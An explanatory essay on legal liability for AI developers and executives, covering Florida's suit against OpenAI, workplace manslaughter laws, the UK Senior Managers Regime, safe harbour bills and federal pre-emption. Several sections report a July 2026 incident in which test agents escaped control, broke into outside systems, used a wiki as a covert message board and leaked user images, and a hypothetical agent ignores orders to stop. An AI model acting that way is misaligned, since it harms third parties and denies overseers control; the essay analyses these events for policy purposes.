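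So far, the two sides have mostly argued about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July because one count relies on a federal law protecting children's data, according to *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* (Tom's Hardware). *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on 10 September that a federal judge had sent the case back. On 28 September, Florida asked the state court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* (Law360) says the request is also directed at Altman.

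That request introduced loss of control as evidence in the case. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the request cites the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The state also argues that OpenAI's leaders, who have publicly supported slowing down, "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI can reply that a lawsuit about what ChatGPT tells its users is a poor basis for controlling research on agents.

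A ruling against Altman would establish that a chief executive who overrules safety staff can be personally liable for the harm that follows. This would matter in a loss-of-control case if, for example, an executive ordered staff to restart a dangerous test. The ruling would not settle whether an executive should have foreseen that an agent would escape, or whether executives owe a duty to strangers who never used their product. A trial court's decision would also not bind courts in other states.

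Private claimants have also sued Altman personally, in the San Francisco case in which Edelson PC filed *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026) and in Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, filed in a federal court in Florida. Florida prosecutors are also conducting a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 university shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

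### Proposals to punish executives

Tsetis co-founded the hair growth supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in AI developers including Anthropic and xAI. He wants leaders to face personal consequences if they release systems they know pose serious risks, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the consequences should be civil or criminal. He argues that executives can use a safety checklist to see what to test, but that personal liability makes them worry about what the list leaves out.

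His experience is relevant because American law treats supplements as food, so they fall under the statute used to convict Dotterweich and Park. But one successful founder's recollection is weak evidence that the threat of punishment made products safer. Some of his conditions are much easier to apply than others. A court could find out whether an executive hid a test result, but would struggle to decide how much money a safety team needs. It could more easily judge whether a company broke a promise. Florida alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team studying how to keep advanced AI from turning against people, but gave it only 1% or 2%.

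Dean Baker favours criminal liability and compares AI executives to drunk drivers. In *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* (Common Dreams, 2026), he accuses the executives of choosing to "endanger the property and lives of others for personal profit". The comparison is useful because drunk driving is a crime even when it causes no harm. But drivers can know the legal alcohol limit in advance, while nobody has an equivalent measure of the risk an AI experiment creates. A legislature could instead prohibit specific acts, such as running a hacking test without live monitoring.

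### Australian workplace manslaughter laws

Several Australian states have made workplace manslaughter a separate offence. In Victoria, an officer whose criminal negligence causes the death of a worker or a member of the public can go to prison for up to 25 years. The offence applies to organisations and their officers, but not to ordinary employees. A similar law for AI would let prosecutors charge an executive who ignored a system's repeated escapes from human control, but not the engineer on duty.

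The first company convicted under Queensland's law was Brisbane Auto Recycling, where a forklift crushed a worker in 2019. The court fined the company A$3 million and gave its two directors suspended prison sentences for a related offence. Most of the early convictions involved small businesses like this one, whose directors worked close to the danger. These cases provide little guidance on how prosecutors would prove a case against the head of a large AI developer.

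There is no good evidence that these laws have saved lives. Australia's rate of workplace deaths roughly halved between 2007 and 2016, before most states had the offence, so later improvements may simply continue that trend.

### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain created the Senior Managers Regime for banks, which began in 2016. Regulators must approve a bank's most senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. When the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager if they prove the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

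An AI version of the UK's Senior Managers Regime would require a developer to name in advance the person responsible for containing its experiments. In 2023, regulators fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for not making sure that a key supplier was ready for a computer migration, which locked many customers out of their accounts. An executive at an AI developer who let agents back into a test without checking that the test was isolated would be making a similar mistake.

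In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which helps enforce the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the firms were reporting on their own industry to their regulator. Regulators have penalised few senior managers. Recklessly causing a bank to fail is a separate crime with a maximum sentence of seven years, but no one was convicted of it in the law's first nine years.

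### Whether the ARCH Act reaches a chief executive

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, which would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, might also make some executives liable. Its definition of a frontier AI developer includes any person who controls the developer "through day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. It excludes passive investors and individual members of a governing body who do not exercise such authority.

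A chief executive who decides when to release models seems to fit this definition. "Person" in American statutes usually includes both individuals and companies, and the exclusion for individual board members also suggests that the Act would otherwise cover individuals. On this reading, the Act would cover a chief executive who also sits on the board, but not an outside director who attends quarterly meetings.

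A court might instead conclude, with good reason, that the definition covers only companies. It covers anyone who controls a developer, "is controlled by" it or is under common control with it, which is standard wording for parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies. Another clause uses almost the same words for a "parent, subsidiary, or affiliate". If the definition covered individuals, it could also cover ordinary engineers, since managers control their daily work, and the institute is unlikely to have wanted a junior engineer to owe $1 billion.

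If the Act covers individuals, an executive who had taken every known precaution could still be bankrupt after a catastrophe. The company could reimburse the executive, since the Act cancels only promises by someone "other than a frontier AI developer" to cover a developer's liability. But read literally, that clause would also cancel liability insurance, because an insurer is not a frontier developer. A state that adopts the Act should say whether it covers individuals, and should exempt insurance from the clause.

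### Who could have prevented the July 2026 attack

Several people at OpenAI probably had the power to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The on-call staff could have recommended stopping the test on 27 June. Whoever approved the restart on 7 July could have waited. Senior research and security leaders could have required live monitoring, and the chief executive could have ordered all of these steps.

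OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the agents' message board. But by 5 July, responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service, so the most important question about any executive is whether they learned of this before the restart. The table applies each rule to the public facts.

| Rule | What the executive must have known | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
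| Taking part in the tort | Facts showing a danger to outsiders, or enough to make the danger obvious | Possible for someone who knew of the takeover and approved the restart |
| Criminal negligence, including workplace manslaughter | Usually, facts that made a risk of death obvious | No liability, because nobody died |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Nothing, if they had the power to prevent the violation | No liability without an underlying offence |
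| Duty of oversight | Warnings that they consciously ignored, or the lack of any real reporting system | Unlikely if the warnings never reached senior leaders |
| Tsetis's proposal | That the system posed serious risks, in most cases | Depends on who received the warnings |
| A Senior Managers Regime for AI | Nothing specific, but they must have failed to take reasonable steps | Strong case against the manager responsible for testing |

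Altman's general awareness of the danger would not be enough to make him liable under most of these rules. In its complaint, Florida quotes his 2023 remark that people should be nervous about an AI "that could hack into computer systems". A claimant could use the remark to show that he understood the type of risk, but would still have to connect him to the decisions made in June and July.

If the law made it an offence to let an AI system break into outside computers, prosecutors relying on the responsible corporate officer doctrine would have to show only that an executive had the authority to prevent the intrusion. Park's defence that he had trusted his subordinates failed partly because inspectors had already told him about the rodents. An executive who knew about the takeover of 5 July would be in a similar position. One who did not know could argue that preventing the attack had been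 impossible, but a court might answer that an executive with authority over the test should have arranged to be told about an event that serious.

### Objections to personal liability

Critics worry that prosecutors will charge whoever is easiest to convict. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, they charged the safety driver and not the company. A developer might also appoint a head of safety to take the blame without giving that person the power to stop a launch. The Australian and British models partly address these concerns by excluding junior staff and recording in advance who is responsible for what. The defence of powerlessness would also protect a head of safety who asked for more time and was refused by the chief executive, and the record of that request would be evidence against the chief executive.

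Personal liability could also encourage concealment. If only knowing conduct is punishable, executives may ask not to receive bad news. If executives are liable simply because they had authority, they have less reason to stay ignorant but more reason to hide an incident once they learn of it. Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, was convicted in 2022 of covering up a data breach that he learned about while federal officials were investigating the company's security. His conviction may deter other cover-ups, but it depended on that investigation. A duty to report serious incidents would work in more cases, especially if prompt reporting counted in the executive's favour. California already makes it a crime for a manager to knowingly conceal certain serious dangers from regulators and employees.

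A third concern is that careful people will refuse to lead AI companies, leaving the jobs to people who worry less about risk. The concern has some historical support. In 1985, Delaware's Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors personally liable for approving the company's sale too hastily. Directors' insurance was already becoming expensive and hard to find, and in 1986 the state let companies protect their directors from damages for carelessness. AI executives can earn enough to accept some personal risk, but a careful person might still refuse a job that could lead to prison for someone else's mistake.

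This concern is more serious under some rules than others. Tsetis would not punish executives for every failure, so a leader who funds safety work properly, listens to warnings and reports problems would have little to fear. The ARCH Act, if it covers chief executives, would give that leader no such protection.

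## Proposals to limit developers' liability

Some critics think American courts already make it too easy to sue companies, and that more lawsuits against AI developers would deprive the public of useful technology. Legislators have proposed several ways to protect developers, usually in return for publishing safety information or accepting outside checks. Other people would keep the right to sue but rely mainly on rules that apply before an accident.

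### Dean Ball's criticism of tort law

In February 2025, Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who later worked on AI at the White House, made one of the fullest cases for limits in two essays in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. The first, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, recounts the history of American liability. For a long time, contracts mostly decided who paid for harm. In the middle of the 20th century, judges and scholars such as Roger Traynor and Guido Calabresi expanded tort law to give manufacturers a reason to make safer goods, and courts began to disregard contracts in which buyers had accepted the risk. Ball stresses that legislatures voted for almost none of this, and says that people who now want AI developers to be liable make the same promise of safer products.

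In Ball's view, those promises failed. Vaccine makers left the market, premiums for medical malpractice insurance rose 30% a year for a time, and towns removed diving boards from swimming pools. Claimants sued the richest plausible defendant, who was not always the most culpable. A few won enormous sums while most people with good claims got nothing. Ball, borrowing from the writer Peter Huber, compares this to a casino.

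Ball's main example is Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper in California who was soaked in the weedkiller Roundup in 2014 and developed cancer. Four years after the accident, a jury awarded him $289 million, which later rulings cut to $21 million. Ball asks why jurors should overrule the expert regulators who had judged the product safe. The example is less one-sided than this suggests, because the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified Roundup's main ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015. But the delay and the large cut to the award do show how slow and erratic courts can be.

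These problems could be worse for general-purpose AI. Suppose a model answers a billion questions a day and one answer in ten million leads to a lawsuit. Its developer would face 100 new lawsuits a day, on subjects from medicine to tax, before juries in 50 states. By the time a court decided what careful design required, the developer would have replaced the model several times.

Ball's history is mainly an argument against strict liability, and a correction added to the essay weakens that argument. Since 1998, the Restatement on product liability has recommended a test closer to negligence for design defects, the kind AI models are most likely to have. Ball suggests that negligence might be the better choice if developers must be liable. Ramakrishnan goes further and argues that negligence suits general-purpose models because it is flexible enough to cover everything they do.

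### Contracts in place of lawsuits

In the second Hyperdimensional essay, Ball explains that software companies have mostly avoided tort law by selling their products "as is" and disclaiming liability in the small print. Ball doubts this protection will last for AI, and thinks developers should negotiate a replacement before courts impose one. Developers could accept a regulator or follow agreed best practices in return for protection from lawsuits.

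Ball also proposes letting AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. A developer might promise to cover millions of dollars of a florist's losses but offer a hospital much less. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about their models. Developers that joined the scheme would be protected from tort claims.

This could work well for the accounting firm in the earlier example. The firm would know in advance what it could recover if the office agent ignored an order to stop, and would not need years of litigation to prove a defect.

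Contracts work much less well for outsiders, people who have no contract with either company, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for them, but the two companies have little reason to offer much. Suppose a separate cut-off switch costs $200 a year and prevents expected losses of $50 to the firm and $500 to outsiders. Society gains $350 from the switch, but if outsiders cannot sue, the firm and the developer save $150 by leaving it out.

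In the July 2026 attack, there was no customer contract that could have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running its own test. The same was true for other third parties. The Institute for Law & AI reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal and used a German wiki as a covert message board.

The agents also leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, who did have a contract with OpenAI. But OpenAI's terms of use have capped its liability to a user at $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is larger. If all 53 had used the free version, they could have recovered at most $5,300 in total under those terms.

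Ball accepts that contracts would probably not deal with catastrophic risks, and suggests technical standards or collective insurance for those. The contract proposal is therefore most useful as a rule for customers' claims. A legislature could adopt it for those claims and still let people who have no contract with the developer sue.

### Safe harbours in return for disclosure or certification

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one for AI in June 2025, in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect developers from civil claims over errors their AI makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a technical description of the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour, warn professionals about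 its known weaknesses, and keep this information up to date. A developer that acted recklessly would lose the protection.

The reasoning is that a professional can check the AI's work and already answers to the client for mistakes. This makes sense for a lawyer who reads a draft before filing it, but less sense for an agent that keeps deleting tax records after an accountant orders it to stop, because the accountant has no chance to correct the mistake. The bill has no general exception for loss of control, so if it covered that agent, the client might be able to sue only the accounting firm. Congress has not passed the bill.

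California's SB 813 proposed a voluntary certification scheme that Hinton, Bengio and Russell backed. Under an early version of the bill, a developer certified by an independent body could use its certificate as a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025.

Certification demands more than disclosure because an outsider has to judge whether the company's precautions are good enough. But certifiers that compete for developers' fees may be lenient, and a certificate issued in March may not reflect what an agent can do in July. Unless the legislature added exceptions, the defence would also protect a developer that obtained its certificate honestly and then ignored new warnings.

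### The Illinois bill on critical harms

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", which kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or a model that acts "with no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The second category describes many losses of control, so the safe harbour would have covered them.

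Under the bill, a developer would qualify for the liability limit if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report on its risk assessments at release. The protocol needs only high-level summaries of matters such as testing and security, and the developer can redact trade secrets. The bill sets no minimum standard for the precautions, and experts told Fortune (2026) that it takes a markedly weak approach to corporate liability.

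The bill would reverse the usual relationship between harm and liability. The table compares the bill with existing negligence law and with strict liability under the ARCH Act. The comparison covers a case in which the developer was careless but not reckless and met the Illinois conditions, and an agent acting on its own damaged property.

| Harm | Owed under negligence law | Owed under SB 3444 | Owed under the ARCH Act |
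|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $900 million | $900 million | Nothing beyond existing law |
| $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | Nothing | $1.1 billion |

Supporters of SB 3444 could argue that only enormous claims need a limit, because only those threaten to bankrupt a developer. The limit on the nuclear industry's liability came with insurance and a fund for victims, but SB 3444 provides neither, so the victims of a careless developer would bear the whole loss.

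The bill is also unclear about internal testing, because its conditions concern what a developer does before and at release. If an unreleased model, like the one behind most of the July attack, caused a catastrophe, a court could decide either that the developer had failed to meet the conditions or that they did not apply. The July attack did far too little damage for the safe harbour to apply.

The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page, the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026.

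### Federal pre-emption

Congress can also limit liability by displacing state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Most tort law is state law, so if Congress displaced state claims against AI developers without creating a federal claim, injured people could have nobody to sue.

The Trump administration favours pre-emption to avoid 50 different sets of rules, as Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* explains. It has also pressured states directly. A Republican legislator's frontier AI bill died in the Utah Senate in 2026 after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

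In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have displaced state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets.

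States could still enforce "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers. Negligence law is one of these, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI, whether OpenAI had been reckless or merely careless. However, Hugging Face could no longer use a violation of SB 53 as evidence. The ARCH Act targets AI developers, but it would probably remain enforceable too, because it concerns compensation, which is not one of the three areas.

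A saving clause of this kind does not guarantee that state claims will survive. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had a driver's airbag, although the federal statute preserved state tort claims. Regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices, and the Court thought the lawsuit would undermine that decision. If federal officials deliberately let developers choose how to contain their agents, a developer could likewise argue that a state lawsuit would undermine the officials' decision. Congress could prevent this by stating that federal AI rules are minimum standards.

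The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

### Rules that apply before an accident

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about their own risks, and it saves money because courts act only after something has gone wrong. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims may never find out whom to sue.

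Shavell's reasoning supports using both liability and regulation for frontier AI. Developers know far more than officials about their models, and most experiments hurt nobody, which favors liability. But the damage from a catastrophe could exceed any developer's assets, and an escaped agent may be hard to trace, which favors regulation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has become a prominent advocate of rules that apply before harm occurs. In June 2026, he wrote that the government should have legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to stop risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger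 model to help build the next one. These measures could prevent harm that no lawsuit could put right, but victims of any harm that still occurred would depend on tort law for compensation.

The FRONTIER Act would similarly require developers to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual audit if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million. The largest developers would also need continuing assessment by a licensed, independent organisation.

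The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the risk continued. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Had the Act been in force in July, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack, because the Act drops SB 53's condition that a reportable loss of control must injure or kill someone. An order to stop the test beforehand would have been much less likely, because the Secretary would have needed to know what was happening inside OpenAI and to find a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

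The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a framework under which government experts would test models before release. If they missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so this check would depend on the government's ability to test models in time. The institute treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the framework's other duties.

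### When compliance becomes a shield

Rules and liability complement each other when a rule sets a minimum and the threat of a lawsuit encourages developers to do more. Rules can also help claimants by producing evidence. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers keep their full assessment reports for five years, and a claimant could demand those reports in court.

Compliance with the Act should not be a complete defence, because a developer can meet its safety standard and still be negligent. A model meets the standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has $10 billion in expected benefits and $1 billion in expected catastrophic harm, and a $20 million precaution would halve that harm. The model meets the standard without the precaution, but omitting it is negligent under the Hand formula because it costs $20 million and would prevent $500 million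 in expected harm. If compliance blocked negligence claims, the developer could omit the precaution without being liable for negligence.

Regulatory approval protects companies from some lawsuits in American courts but not others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked a patient's claims over a catheter that burst during surgery, because the federal statute displaced state requirements for devices that had passed a detailed federal review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a musician who had lost an arm sue a drug company over a warning label that regulators had approved, because Congress had not displaced such claims and the company could have strengthened the label itself. AI developers will usually resemble the drug company, because they learn about new dangers before regulators do.

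The case for a liability shield is stronger if the rules are demanding and current, an outsider checks compliance, and victims can get compensation elsewhere. The United States protects makers of childhood vaccines from many lawsuits, but a tax on each dose pays for a compensation fund.

The FRONTIER Act's one strong liability shield protects the licensed organisations that assess the largest developers. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an assessor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A bank that lost $2 billion could not sue an assessor, even if the assessor had lied. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, because one mistake could bankrupt them. That concern about mistakes does not justify protecting deliberate lies, although an assessor that lied would still risk losing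 its licence.

### What developers have said about liability

OpenAI's position on Illinois bill SB 3444 changed within weeks. It supported the bill in April 2026, after previously opposing bills that could have made AI companies liable, according to a Wired article quoted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

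In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" (Miller 2026, in a May edition of *It's just a bill*). She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help to align state rules with emerging national standards, and had been silent about the safe harbour. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which requires developers to publish information only as a condition of the safe harbour. Without the safe harbour, very little of the bill would remain.

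OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 instead, which requires outside audits and became law in July. The law gives individuals no right to sue, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*, so endorsing it does not show that either company wants to pay victims. In court, OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT is not a product.

Anthropic has become more supportive of regulation. In a July 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, it asked legislators to remove provisions for enforcement before harm occurred and rely instead on holding developers responsible for catastrophes they caused. By June 2026 it wanted binding rules, with penalties linked to a company's worldwide revenue. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also wanted state rules to remain unless Congress passed something at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal. A company can support both rules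 and liability, but revenue-based penalties go to the government rather than to the people harmed.

In a 2025 podcast interview that Ball quotes, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that companies cannot deploy powerful AI systems unless a human accepts legal responsibility for them, and that no society would let people excuse themselves by saying "AI did that".
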